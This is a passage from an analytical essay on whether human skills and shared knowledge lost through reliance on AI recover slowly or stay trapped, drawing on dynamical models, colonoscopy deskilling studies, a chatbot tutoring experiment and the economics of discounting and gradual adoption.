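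If p, the share of tasks delegated, can change, there are two stable states: full skill with no delegation, and no skill with full delegation. Between them is a saddle where the person is as good as the AI. The saddle is at a delegation share of one third for an AI with a skill of 0.5, and about 5 per cent for an AI with a skill of 0.9. With the better AI, a person who also has a skill of 0.9 gradually becomes independent if they start by delegating 4 per cent of their tasks, but eventually loses the skill if they start at 6 per cent. The two cases would look alike for a while because both pass close to the saddle.

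The model has no hysteresis when the amount of delegation is a driver fixed from outside. If people choose how much to delegate, delegation becomes part of the system, which is then bistable even though the skill equation is the same. A temporary break from AI can then have a lasting benefit, because a person may regain enough skill to prefer working alone when the AI returns. But if they go straight back to delegating most of their work, they lose the skill again.

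As in Park and colleagues' model, this second stable state requires an AI that is worse than the best people. If the AI never makes a mistake, delegation can only rise and everyone who uses it at all ends up dependent, though this may take a very long time. Huang and Vishnoi use Δ = 2 and κ = 3 in their figures. With these settings, if a person starts with a skill of 0.98 and initially delegates 1 per cent of their tasks, their skill stays above 0.9 for more than 400 time units, then falls to 0.1 in roughly a tenth of that time. Researchers who ended a study during the first phase would wrongly conclude that light AI use is harmless.

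*Cognitive Debt* (Meng, 2026) assumes that the amount of skill people gain doesn't depend on how much they already have, which rules out a skill trap of Battu's kind. Each period, people lose a fixed share of their skill and gain an amount that depends on how much they work without AI and how much they practise. For a given amount of AI use and practice, skill therefore approaches a single long-run level at the rate at which it depreciates. If people lose 10 per cent of their skill a year, half of any gap between their current skill and that level closes in about 6.6 years.

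Meng's model also includes a "debt", the stock of AI-assisted work that people could not reproduce or check themselves. This debt grows with interest unless people clear it through deliberate practice. A person who gave up AI and did no such practice would regain their skill through ordinary work, but their debt would keep growing without limit, so any permanent damage would come from the assumed interest rate.

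### Knowledge that a whole community shares

*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) distinguishes general knowledge, such as how diseases work, from particular knowledge, such as a patient's symptoms. A doctor has to combine the two. When people make an effort to learn, they produce both kinds, but only the particular knowledge benefits them personally. An AI that gives accurate personal advice makes this effort less worthwhile, so people contribute less to general knowledge.

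General knowledge also goes out of date as the world changes. The model measures it by the precision, X, of the community's best estimate of the current state of the world:

1/Xₜ₊₁ = 1/(Xₜ + new knowledge) + Σ²

where Σ² is the uncertainty that change adds in each period. When X is small, the community loses about Σ²X² per period. Halving its knowledge therefore cuts the effort needed to maintain that knowledge to a quarter.

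Whether knowledge recovers depends on whether people's actual effort falls by more than that. The cost of effort e is e^m/m, and when general knowledge X is scarce, people's effort is proportional to X^(1/(2(m − 1))). The threshold between recovery and continued decline is m = 1.25. With m = 1.5, halving knowledge halves effort, but the remaining effort is more than enough to maintain the knowledge that is left, so knowledge grows again. With m = 1.2, halving knowledge reduces effort to less than a fifth of its previous level, and knowledge continues to shrink.

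The dividing line, m = 1.25, is the same with or without AI. If m is above 1.25, even a very accurate AI cannot keep general knowledge at zero. If m is below 1.25, a community whose knowledge has fallen far enough won't recover after it gives up AI, which is hysteresis in the strict sense. In this lower range, AI raises the unstable threshold, and a sufficiently accurate AI removes the high-knowledge state.

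An m below 1.25 is a demanding condition, because it means that when knowledge is scarce, a 1 per cent fall in the reward for learning reduces effort by more than 4 per cent. Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, object that Acemoglu and colleagues never measure this response. Kallel and El Louadi expect it to vary widely, because licences, liability and professional pride keep doctors and engineers learning even when a machine gives good answers.

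The best-known sign of falling effort comes from Stack Overflow, a public site where programmers answer each other's questions. Kallel and El Louadi cite research that found about a quarter fewer questions there in the six months after ChatGPT appeared, relative to comparable sites. Programmers may have reasoned just as much in private, or spent the time on harder problems, so the drop in public questions doesn't measure how much less they learned.

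Kallel and El Louadi also criticise the assumption that AI adds nothing to general knowledge, and give the example of AlphaFold, a system whose predictions of protein structures scientists everywhere can use. If machines added 1 per cent of the highest possible precision in every period, general knowledge could not fall below about a tenth of that maximum, even if people learned nothing. Professionals who keep learning regardless of AI would have the same effect. When Acemoglu and colleagues add AI-generated data to their model, they similarly find that the low state remains but has some knowledge in it.

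Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, raises a different objection, that the model's generations are identical and never overlap. Older people who learned before AI could teach younger ones, and Robbins argues that including them would change which states are stable. They would slow the decline, but they would prevent it only if the people they teach go on to teach others.

The decline may be slow even in the original model. Suppose a community starts with half the highest possible precision and then stops learning completely. Its precision falls to a tenth of the starting value after 18 periods, but takes 198 periods to fall to a hundredth. Since people continue to learn a little, the actual decline would take even longer.

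According to a summary by the MIT Stone Center, the model implies a temporary moratorium on AI that gives personal advice, to rebuild general knowledge above the tipping point, followed by a permanent cap on the AI's accuracy. The moratorium can work because this unstable threshold is lower without AI. Knowledge between the two thresholds declines with AI but recovers without it. If a community's knowledge is below the lower threshold, a moratorium alone would fail.

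The models give different answers mainly because they make different assumptions about how people learn when skill or knowledge is scarce.

| Model | If people give up AI completely | If AI stays available |
|---|---|---|
| Park and colleagues | Skill returns from any level | Two stable states, or only dependence once the AI matches full human skill |
| Battu, γ = 2 | Capacity returns only from above 0.046 | Two stable states at low AI use, collapse at high use |
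| Battu, γ = 1 | Capacity returns from any level above zero | One stable state for each amount of AI use |
| Huang and Vishnoi | Skill returns from any level above zero | Two stable states, or only dependence if the AI never errs |
| Meng | Skill returns from any level | One long-run skill level for each amount of AI use and practice |
| Acemoglu and colleagues, m below 1.25 | Knowledge returns only from above a threshold | Two stable states, or only collapse if the AI is very accurate |

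None of these models includes the political influence that most concerns Kulveit and colleagues. The column about giving up AI is relevant only if people can still decide to do so. If they no longer can, it helps little that a skill would return quickly without AI.

### AI that changes faster than people do

These results describe where a system ends up if the AI stays the same for long enough. Park and colleagues admit that fixing the AI's skill is a limitation, and their own estimates show that it is a serious one. They average AI scores on four tests, relative to human experts. On this measure, GPT-3.5 scores 0.57 and GPT-4, which they date to the same month in 2023, scores 0.86. GPT-4.1 scores 0.96 two years later. The measure cannot exceed 1, so it can show little further progress.

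If human skills have a relaxation time of five years, people close only about a third of the gap to a new equilibrium in the 25 months between the releases of GPT-4 and GPT-4.1. A survey at the end of that period would mostly reflect habits formed with weaker AI or none. Finding that people had kept most of their skills would be weak evidence that they could keep them with the AI they have now.

Rapid change can also make slow recovery look like bistability. If AI use rose and fell within a decade or two, skills could lag far behind it even if there were no threshold. A difference between skill levels during the rise and the fall would then not support Battu's model over one in which all lost skill recovers.

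Ghosts are also less likely when the driver changes quickly. In Battu's example, the fall in capacity is delayed by more than 20 time units only if AI intensity settles between about 0.58 and 0.62. If AI use keeps rising, it passes through this range and capacity falls much sooner. A ghost would therefore be a more plausible explanation for a long plateau in people's skills if AI use had also levelled off.

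## What happens to skills and habits when AI is taken away?

In models such as Battu's, whether a lost skill returns depends on how fast people relearn it when little of it is left. To measure that, researchers would have to take AI away from people who had long relied on it and test them repeatedly, which hardly anyone has done. Most experiments remove the AI and test people within minutes, and a widely reported study of doctors never withdrew it. One study that followed doctors for months after they stopped using AI found no significant loss, but it could have missed a moderate one.

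### A bad first day

Suppose two groups of workers both perform 20 per cent worse than before on the day they lose their AI. One group relearns with a relaxation time of two weeks, so after four weeks its deficit is below 3 per cent. The other group is stuck at 20 per cent. A test on the first day can't distinguish the two groups.

In *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification*, Trattner (2026) proposes two measures for studies of people who check claims with AI. One is the "tool-removal cost", which is how much worse people do without the tool than with it at a given moment. People can do worse without the tool even if they haven't lost any skill. For example, someone who adds up bills with a calculator is slower without it, even if their arithmetic is as good as ever.

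Trattner's other measure, the "epistemic transfer effect", compares people who practised in different ways by testing them some time later on new claims, without AI. If those who practised with AI do worse than those who practised alone, they have less skill than they could have had. But they may never have learned the skill, in which case nothing has decayed and they may be able to learn it as easily as any other beginner.

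Neither measure shows recovery unless researchers repeat the test. Later scores show how fast people forget if they don't use the skill between tests, or how fast they relearn if they work without AI.

### Students who practised with a chatbot

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with GPT-4 at a large high school in Turkey, involving nearly 1,000 students in about fifty classes in the autumn of 2023. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, and the students practised problems and then took an exam without books or laptops. During practice, some classes used a plain chatbot, some used a tutor version that gave hints but not answers, and some had only their books and notes.

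The plain chatbot raised practice scores by 48 per cent and the tutor by 127 per cent. But in the exam, the students who had practised without AI averaged 0.321 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the plain-chatbot group scored 0.054 lower, a drop of 17 per cent. The tutor group scored 0.004 lower, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

The exam came straight after the practice and asked similar questions, so the 17 per cent mostly measures what students failed to learn in that session. It doesn't show that they lost mathematics they already knew, and nobody tested whether they caught up in later lessons. Bastani and colleagues also found that students in the plain-chatbot group didn't think they had learned less. This could slow recovery outside school, because people who don't realise they have fallen behind have little reason to catch up.

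Park and colleagues use this experiment in two ways that the design doesn't support. The 17 per cent is the average shortfall across the exams that followed each session, but they treat it as a decline that built up over four sessions and derive a forgetting rate of 4.7 per cent per session. They also write that students who kept some practice "recovered fully" while those who delegated everything had persistent deficits, as one would expect with two basins of attraction. But the tutor group and the plain-chatbot group were different students, and the experiment didn't follow either group after the AI had gone.

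Other short experiments give mixed results. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), people solved 12 problems with AI and then lost access to it. They solved 57 per cent of the last three problems, less than people who never had AI, and skipped more. Some of this difference may come from how the researchers screened participants. They excluded people who couldn't solve basic fraction problems, but people in the AI group could have passed by submitting the AI's answers.

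The extra skipping suggests that people partly lost patience. Impatience could wear off within a day, whereas a gap in knowledge lasts until they learn the material. An experiment that ends after three problems is too short to distinguish the two.

*Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) found no harm when people answered follow-up questions without AI, and a modest gain for those with less education. The questions came immediately after the main task and didn't involve a new task that used the same skills. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who had asked an AI for help with logic puzzles later solved 3.42 a minute without it, compared with 3.86 for those who hadn't asked. People chose whether to ask, so weaker or less interested solvers may have asked more often.

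Trattner describes two longer studies. In a four-week study by Rani and colleagues, people's accuracy straight after using AI declined from week to week. The study had no group without AI, so the decline may have had another cause, such as boredom. In a working paper, Strömberg and colleagues followed 26,811 Chinese secondary-school students for 30 months. After students adopted AI, their homework scores rose, their closed-book exam scores fell, and they later did worse in entrance examinations.

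This is a large study with a 30-month record, but the students lost the AI only in the exam room. The record doesn't follow any students after they gave up AI. The estimates also rely on comparing students who adopted AI at different times, and these students may have differed in other ways.

### Polish doctors who still had the AI

In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems can mark suspicious spots on the screen. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced such a system in late 2021. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the system was introduced and in the three months after.

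The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients before the AI was introduced and in 22.4 per cent of 648 patients afterwards. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found only this one study with direct evidence that clinicians lose skill.

The AI stayed in the clinics, although Fortune (2025) reported that the doctors did worse after the tools had been taken away, and Park and colleagues also describe the AI as removed. The system switched itself on or off depending on the date, and the researchers counted the patients examined while it was off. The study therefore shows how doctors performed on days without AI when they would soon have it again, but it can't show whether they would have recovered if the AI had been removed permanently.

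It is also uncertain whether the doctors lost skill. Poland suspended its national screening programme in January 2022, so the centres had room for more patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. Doctors may have been more rushed, or the new patients may have had fewer adenomas. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex and still found a decline, but they couldn't adjust for everything that might have changed.

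On days with AI, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of patients, also below the 28.4 per cent from before the AI arrived. In an earlier randomised trial, the same device had raised detection by about 20 per cent, so detection with AI should have been about 34 per cent if nothing else had changed. Either the doctors had become so much worse that the AI couldn't make up for it, or something else reduced detection on all days. Three months of part-time use seems a short time for doctors with an average of 28 years of experience to lose so much skill, so changes in patients and workload probably explain part of the fall.

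The same figures show how much the effect of removing the tool can differ from a change over time. In the months after the AI arrived, doctors' detection rate was 2.9 percentage points lower without it than with it. Given the number of patients, the true difference could be anywhere from about 2 points higher to 7 points lower. Compared with the period before the AI arrived, the rate without it was 6 points lower.

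Two measurements also can't show how fast a skill decays. Park and colleagues fit a forgetting rate of 2 per cent a week, which produces the observed 21 per cent relative fall over 12 weeks only if doctors delegated all their work, but the AI was on in about 53 per cent of the colonoscopies. The fall could equally have happened in the first week and then stopped, for instance if doctors paid less attention once they were used to having help.

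A longer study in Japan found no such decline in detection without AI. In *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, Okumura and colleagues (2025) followed doctors from 2021 to 2023 at one centre where half of the examination units had AI. They compared 2,356 colonoscopies with AI and 2,356 similar ones without it. According to the *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026), the study covered 53 doctors, and those who had detected the most adenomas beforehand continued to improve without AI.

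Both the Japanese and the Polish doctors still did many colonoscopies without AI. This practice may have protected the Japanese doctors' skill, but it doesn't explain why the two studies disagree. Neither study randomly assigned doctors to work with or without AI, and neither withdrew it.

### Norwegian doctors who gave it up

In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) studied thirteen doctors at three Norwegian clinics who worked first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. Each doctor aimed to do at least 100 colonoscopies in each phase, and together they did 5,013. The researchers recorded how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, which is easier to record than an adenoma because it doesn't require a laboratory test.

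| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group did significantly better or worse after the AI was removed than before it was introduced. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss of skill in the Polish study may disappear once the AI is removed. Their results are compatible with this, but also with no loss of skill or with a moderate, lasting loss.

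The experienced doctors gained nothing from the AI, so they may hardly have relied on it. The less experienced doctors did gain, but they were also still learning. Their colonoscopies in the last phase took place on average 17 months later than those in the first. In that time they might have improved considerably without AI, so an unchanged score could hide a loss of skill. A group that never used AI would have shown how much improvement to expect.

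The study was also too small to rule out a moderate loss. In both groups, the 95 per cent range for the change between the first and last phases includes a fall of about 5 percentage points, and the fall in Poland was 6 points. By the usual formula, detecting a change from 30 to 35 per cent takes about 1,370 colonoscopies per phase. The less experienced doctors did only 476 in the last phase, and three of them did 14, 17 and 25.

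The researchers combined all the colonoscopies after AI was withdrawn into one detection rate. Suppose detection fell by 6 points on the first day and recovered with a relaxation time of four weeks. Averaged over four months, the deficit would be only about 1.4 points, which this study could not have detected. So the study provides some evidence against a large, lasting loss, but very little about the first weeks.

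The follow-up was also fairly short. The average colonoscopy in the last phase came about four months after the average one with AI for the experienced doctors, and about six months after for the others. The average time since the withdrawal must have been shorter.

*The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that doctors trained with AI later got better results when working independently than doctors trained in the usual way. The study included only six doctors in total, so differences in talent could easily explain this.

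| Study | Exposure to AI | Time from the end of AI use to the test | Performance without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bastani and colleagues | Practice in four 90-minute sessions | None | 17% lower with the plain chatbot, no clear change with the tutor |
| *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* | 12 problems | None | Fewer problems solved, more skipped |
| *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* | One task | None | No harm, modest gain for people with less education |
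| Budzyń and colleagues | 3 months, on some days | AI use continued | Detection fell from 28.4% to 22.4% |
| Okumura and colleagues | 3 years, in half of the units | AI use continued | No decline |
| Pedersen and colleagues | About 100 or more colonoscopies for most doctors | Up to several months | No significant change |

### Habits that outlast the tool

Different effects of AI may fade at different speeds. *When ChatGPT is gone*, a study of creative tasks, reports that people's creativity fell back to its earlier level without the chatbot, while their ideas stayed more alike than before. A researcher who measured only creativity would have concluded that the chatbot's effect had ended.

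The remaining similarity may not be permanent. People may remember particular ideas or ways of setting out an answer, and those memories could fade over months. Testing this would require measuring the similarity several times after people lose access to the chatbot and comparing it with the similarity among people who never used one.

Kallel and El Louadi cite a laboratory study by Kosmyna and colleagues in which people wrote essays with or without a language model. When those who had used the model later had to write without it, they did worse than people who had never used it. Kallel and El Louadi consider this weak evidence because the study was small and short and nobody has established how long the effect lasts.

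Written language provides a much larger record, but the writers didn't lose access to AI. Some words that chatbots use unusually often, such as "delve", became more common in academic papers after ChatGPT appeared, and some later became rarer. The decline could mean that scholars went back to their old way of writing, but they may instead have deleted words that had become a sign of AI use, or newer chatbots may have used them less.

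### An emptier website and a four-week ban

The decline in questions on Stack Overflow continued after ChatGPT's first six months. Kallel and El Louadi note that activity has fallen to levels last seen years earlier. But programmers have had AI throughout, so the cause is still present and nobody knows whether they would return to the site without it.

They might not, because people ask questions where they expect good answers, and experts visit sites with questions worth answering. If both groups have left, a programmer who comes back alone finds few experts, like an airline returning alone to Berlin. If this feedback is strong enough, the site could stay empty after AI is gone. If it is weak, or if the old answers are enough to attract people, the site would slowly fill up again.

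The research that Kallel and El Louadi cite compared Stack Overflow's decline with activity in regions where access to ChatGPT was restricted. The comparison helps show that ChatGPT caused the decline, but not what happens when people lose a tool they are used to, because people in those regions never had much access to it.

Italy's data-protection authority had ChatGPT blocked in the country from the end of March 2023 until late April. A study of Italian programmers or writers on the first day of the ban could have measured how much they relied on it. But ChatGPT had been public for only four months, so users had had little time to lose skills that took years to learn.

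The ban was also too short to reveal much about slow relearning. With a relaxation time of three months, people would close only about a quarter of their deficit in four weeks. Even if their output returned to normal during the ban, they may have relearned nothing, because they could have used another tool, asked a colleague or got around the block with software that hides their location.

These limits are more severe for service outages. Outages usually last hours, and a user who expects the AI back by the afternoon may put off the work. At best, then, an outage shows how much performance drops immediately after people lose the tool. But outages recur, so researchers could check whether the first-day deficit grows as people use AI for longer.

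### Fewer jobs for beginners

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen reported in August 2026 that the employment gap between young workers in the jobs most exposed to AI and their peers was widening. Even if AI is the whole cause, this can't show whether the gap would close if AI use fell, because AI use was rising throughout the period covered.

We would expect a widening gap in any of three situations. Firms may adjust hiring to AI use almost at once, and the gap would then close soon after they stopped using AI. They may adjust slowly, and the gap would then keep widening for a while before closing. Or they may have dismantled their training programmes and be unable to restart them.

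The gap could also close for firms but not for the workers who missed out. The group aged 22 to 25 is made up of different people every few years. If firms start hiring beginners again, employment in that group recovers, but those who missed their chance will have grown too old to be counted in it. Like people who graduate in a recession, they may need much longer to catch up.

A profession can take decades to recover from a pause in hiring without being permanently stuck. Suppose firms hire no beginners for five years and then go back to normal. Ten years after that, the profession has hardly anyone with 10 to 15 years of experience. The gap moves up through the ranks until the missing recruits would have retired, about 40 years after they would have started. One firm can fill its gap by hiring from others, but the whole profession can do so only by training extra people later.

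This shortage would become a trap only if each remaining expert also trained fewer beginners (γ above 1 in Battu's model). To test this, researchers could check whether hiring of beginners recovers more at firms that cut back on AI because of its price, a new rule or a security problem than at similar firms that kept it. Firms with few experienced staff left would be the most informative.

### An experiment that could separate slow from stuck

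Budzyń and colleagues call for randomised crossover trials, in which the same doctors work with and without AI in random order. Neither these trials nor Battu's proposed withdrawal experiment would have all the features needed to tell slow relearning from a second stable state.

Researchers should stagger the withdrawal of AI. Suppose 60 hospital departments take part, and a lottery decides which never get the AI, which keep it throughout, and which lose it after 6, 12 or 24 months. If a national screening programme then stops, as one did in Poland, the change affects departments with and without AI in the same month, so researchers can separate its effect from that of the withdrawal. The departments that never had AI show how much people would have improved without it.

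Tests should begin on the first day without AI and continue at widening intervals, for example after 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 52 weeks. Early tests would catch a deficit that fades within a month, and later ones would show whether any deficit remains. Between tests, participants should do their normal work without AI, and researchers should record how much participants practise and check that they don't use AI elsewhere.

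Counting adenomas in real patients would require too many patients. Detecting a fall from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent requires about 820 colonoscopies per group for every test, and detecting a recovery of half that loss requires about 3,200. It would be easier to show all the doctors the same recordings, in which experts have already marked the polyps, because every doctor then faces cases of the same difficulty. Trattner warns that doctors can learn from repeated tests, so some participants should take only the last one.

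The most important measurement is how fast people relearn at different levels of remaining skill. The table compares three simple patterns, where H is the share of full skill that remains. Each pattern is scaled so that relearning speed is 1 at H = 0.5.

| Remaining skill (H) | Speed proportional to the gap, 1 − H | Speed proportional to H(1 − H) | Speed proportional to H²(1 − H) |
|---|---|---|---|
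| 80% | 0.4 | 0.64 | 1.02 |
| 50% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 20% | 1.6 | 0.64 | 0.26 |
| 5% | 1.9 | 0.19 | 0.02 |

The last pattern is the one that creates a trap in Battu's model. At 80 per cent of full skill, the fastest pattern is only about two and a half times as fast as the slowest, but at 5 per cent it is 100 times as fast. Even if the whole Polish decline was lost skill, those doctors kept about 79 per cent of their earlier detection rate. Experiments on people like them would reveal little about a trap, which would be at much lower skill levels.

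Hospitals shouldn't let doctors lose 95 per cent of their skill, so the lowest skill levels have to be studied in other people. Researchers could teach volunteers a new skill, such as a programming language, and then have AI do the work for randomly chosen periods of up to several years. Once the AI is taken away, they should compare the volunteers with first-time learners who have the same scores. If the volunteers improve faster, they have kept something the test doesn't measure and are better placed to recover than their scores suggest.

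Individuals may recover their skills even when their organisations don't, so the study should withdraw AI from whole teams at once and randomly give some of them an experienced colleague who has never stopped practising. If all the teams improve, but those without such a colleague improve more slowly, the skill is slow to return. If the teams without one fail to improve or get worse for years, while similar teams that kept slightly more skill recover unaided, a second stable state is the better explanation.

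Such a study would take several years, but Pedersen and colleagues could take a rough first look sooner, because they already have records of 1,521 colonoscopies from after the withdrawal. If they grouped these by weeks since each doctor stopped using AI, they could see whether detection dipped at first and then rose. With about 300 colonoscopies in the first month, the standard error would be roughly 2.6 percentage points, so they could detect only a large dip.

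## Does the difference matter for decisions made today?

Studies that could distinguish slow relearning from a second stable state would take years, and employers are deciding now how much to rely on AI. They need to wait for the answer only if it would change what they do.

### When waiting is enough

Waiting works only if the system is already recovering. A system in a second stable state has to be pushed past the unstable threshold, or it will return to that state. Suppose managers remove two thirds of the phosphorus from a murky lake that starts at X = 2 in the lake equation. If b is 0.51, the treatment shortens recovery from about 50 steps to 5. If b is 0.4, the lake is still above its threshold of 0.5 after treatment, so the phosphorus climbs back to 2.

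Francis and colleagues simulated a manager who checks a murky lake every five years. If the water isn't within 20 per cent of the desired state, the manager cuts the phosphorus load again, by either 0.01 or 0.1 in the model's units. Long transients were fairly common with the smaller cuts, and the larger cuts shortened them.

This follows from the square-root law. If the load is already 0.001 below the value at which the murky equilibrium vanishes, a first cut of 0.01 makes the passage about three times as fast, and a first cut of 0.1 makes it about ten times as fast.

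After a small cut, the lake may look unchanged at the first two checks, so the manager could give up too soon, as managers of real lakes may have done. Alternatively, the manager could keep cutting and credit the last cut with a recovery that the first had made inevitable.

Some actions help under either explanation. Francis and colleagues suggest that near a ghost it may be best to both cut the load and treat the lake directly, for example by locking up its phosphorus. If the lake is bistable, this might still work, because the cut lowers the barrier and the treatment pushes the lake towards it. They also describe a model of the Cedar Creek grassland in which regular haying restored the native plants at both low and high nitrogen, though the amount needed varied.

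Even when recovery is possible, it may not be worth the cost. *Renewable Natural Resources with Tipping Points* (2025) analyses a harvested stock that reproduces less well below a tipping point. If reproduction is much lower there, harvesting less is expensive, and a second threshold can appear below the tipping point. Above this second threshold, the best policy is to harvest sparingly until the stock recovers. Below it, recovery presumably costs more than it returns, so a sensible owner would leave the stock depleted.

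### When slow is nearly as bad as permanent

Suppose a profession loses some of its skill and regains it with a relaxation time of 60 years. The average shortfall over a 40-year career that starts just after the loss is 73 per cent of what it would be if the loss were permanent. Over a politician's four-year term starting at the same time, it is 97 per cent.

Economists compare costs at different dates by discounting them. At 3 per cent a year, a loss of 100 next year counts as about 97 today. If a permanent loss costs the same amount every year, the share of its present cost that falls in the first T years is 1 − e^(−rT), where r is the discount rate. At 3 per cent, a loss that ends after 50 years has about 78 per cent of the present cost of one that never ends.

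The last two columns of the table show the most it would be worth paying for an immediate, complete restoration, measured in years of the initial loss.

| Discount rate | Share of a permanent loss's cost in the first 50 years | Value of restoration if the loss is permanent | Value if it fades with a relaxation time of 60 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 92% | 20 | 15 |
| 3% | 78% | 33 | 21 |
| 1% | 39% | 100 | 38 |
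| 0.1% | 5% | 1,000 | 57 |
| 0 | Practically none | No limit | 60 |

At a 3 per cent discount rate, knowing whether the loss is permanent changes the decision only if restoration costs as much as about 21 to 33 years of losses. A restoration that costs 15 years of losses is worth buying even if the loss is temporary, and one that costs 40 isn't worth buying even if the loss is permanent.

The difference matters a great deal if the discount rate is near zero. The total discounted loss then grows almost without limit if the loss is permanent, but never exceeds 60 years of loss at the initial level if it fades. People who think the welfare of future generations should count as much as our own may prefer such a rate.

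But a skill can also become useless. A 2 per cent chance of this each year has the same effect as a 2 per cent discount rate, and the first 50 years then account for 63 per cent of the expected loss. Growth has the opposite effect, so if the yearly loss grows by 2 per cent a year along with the economy, a 3 per cent discount rate has the effect of a 1 per cent rate.

This calculation leaves out what people do during a slow recovery, which can cause a permanent loss of something else. A hospital short of experienced doctors may close its training programme. If citizens lost most of their influence for 30 years, whoever held power could rewrite the constitution, and the new rules could outlast the cause of the original loss.

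### A healthy state can also be temporary

A profession that still performs well after years of AI use may be in a stable state, or it may be passing slowly by a ghost attractor. Hastings (2024) explains that the two cases are hard to tell apart in ecology because the transient behaviour of one system is the same as the long-term behaviour of a similar system without transients.

Suppose someone thinks a healthy state is equally likely to be stable or transient, and that a transient is equally likely to last any length of time up to 100 years. A stable state is certain to last 20 years without a shift, and a transient has an 80 per cent chance of doing so. Seeing 20 years without a shift should therefore raise their estimate of the chance that the state is stable only from 50 to about 56 per cent.

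Boettiger (2019), in *Conservation decision-making under long transients*, used a noisy version of the budworm equation to simulate a manager who mistakes a long transient for bistability. If a low, harmless population is stable, the manager can ignore small increases because the population falls back by itself. Near a ghost attractor, the population keeps drifting upwards, so ignoring small increases can lead to an outbreak.

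Boettiger then let the manager update these beliefs as new data arrived. A manager with firm initial beliefs learned the truth late. A more open-minded one learned less but acted more cautiously, and Boettiger concludes that precaution is sometimes better than knowledge. The cautious manager probably learned less because it kept the population low, where both explanations make similar predictions.

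Outside a simulation, this approach requires an organisation that records what it expected, compares it with what happened and changes course. Johnson writes in *Governing for Learning* that conservation agencies rarely achieve this, because they often don't structure their repeated decisions so that learning accumulates.

Holding a system in a good transient can take little effort if managers start early. Francis and colleagues note that in a model food chain with temporary chaos, rare and very small adjustments to the populations can save the top predator, but the adjustments have to continue indefinitely. For marine ecosystems, *Principles for managing marine ecosystems prone to tipping points* (2016) suggests that acting early to preserve resilience is likely to be more affordable and effective than trying to reverse a collapse.

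### Adopting AI before the answer is known

An employer or regulator who can't tell whether a loss would be permanent can still decide how fast to adopt AI. *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) models a regulator who can learn whether an AI is harmful only by letting people use it. The model has two periods, and wider use in the first makes any harm more likely to show.

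Suppose the harm, if there is any, is four times as large as the benefit, and the second period counts 90 per cent as much as the first. If the regulator can withdraw the AI after the first period, full adoption is best when the chance of harm is below about 39 per cent. If adoption is irreversible, full adoption is best only when that chance is below about 15 per cent, and at a 25 per cent chance of harm the best adoption rate is half. These figures follow from Gans's assumptions, but the printed formula for the reversible case has a sign error and would give 61 per cent instead of 39.

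In the reversible case, the harm stops when the AI is withdrawn. But if a skill has a relaxation time of 60 years, 85 per cent of the loss would remain ten years after withdrawal. For a regulator planning a decade ahead, slow recovery is therefore much closer to the irreversible case.

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* also favours gradual adoption when society learns about the risks over time. If the damage is large and grows with the technology's productivity, the best response to faster technical progress is slower adoption. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, propose that regulators decide whether an algorithm needs a restricted trial first, and then use the results to release or withdraw it.

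A three-month trial would probably miss loss of skill, which appears only in people who use the AI, possibly after years. But a longer trial in a few dozen hospital departments could detect it, so there is no need to expose a whole profession.

### Measures that help either way

The table compares measures against loss of skill under the two explanations.

| Measure | If recovery is only slow | If there is a second stable state | Main cost |
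|---|---|---|---|
| Regular work without AI | Leaves less skill to regain | Can keep people above the threshold | Lower output or worse results |
| Experts who keep practising | Speeds up relearning | Can help others back across the threshold | Pay for work that AI could do |
| Staying able to withdraw the AI | Lets recovery start sooner | Can stop the decline before the threshold | Spare staff, old equipment and drills |
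| Withdrawing the AI and waiting | Works eventually | Fails below the threshold | The loss during the wait |
| A little retraining everywhere | Shortens every recovery | Has no lasting effect where people stay below the threshold | Teaching time |
| Intensive retraining in a few places | Works, but saves less time overall | Can restore those places | Teaching time, and neglect of other places |

The first three measures make sense under both explanations. Being able to withdraw an AI quickly is useful even if its use has already crossed a threshold, because a short enough overshoot does no lasting damage.

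The explanation does matter for the two kinds of retraining. Suppose AI has reduced ten professions to a capacity of 0.02 in Battu's model, and the government can add 0.2 in total. If it divides this equally, each profession reaches 0.04. With γ = 2, that is below the threshold of 0.046, so all ten decline again even without AI. If it instead raises four to 0.07, those four recover. With γ = 1, all ten recover anyway, and dividing the effort equally saves about 40 per cent more time in total than concentrating it on four.

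What people give up by regularly working without AI depends on how good the AI is. Park and colleagues simulated workers using an AI with 90 per cent of full human skill. One AI-free day a week nearly doubled the workers' final skill, from 0.16 to 0.31, but that was still less than a third of full skill. Two days raised it to 0.53.

Park and colleagues estimate that people produce about 20 per cent less on AI-free days, so one such day in five reduces a week's output by 4 per cent. If the AI doubled people's output, the same day would reduce the week's output by 10 per cent.

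In medicine, patients may be the ones harmed. If AI caused the whole rise in the less experienced Norwegian doctors' detection rate, they would miss polyps in about 8 of every 100 patients on a day without it. They could avoid this by practising on recordings. The experienced doctors gained nothing from the AI, so a day without it would probably have done their patients little harm.
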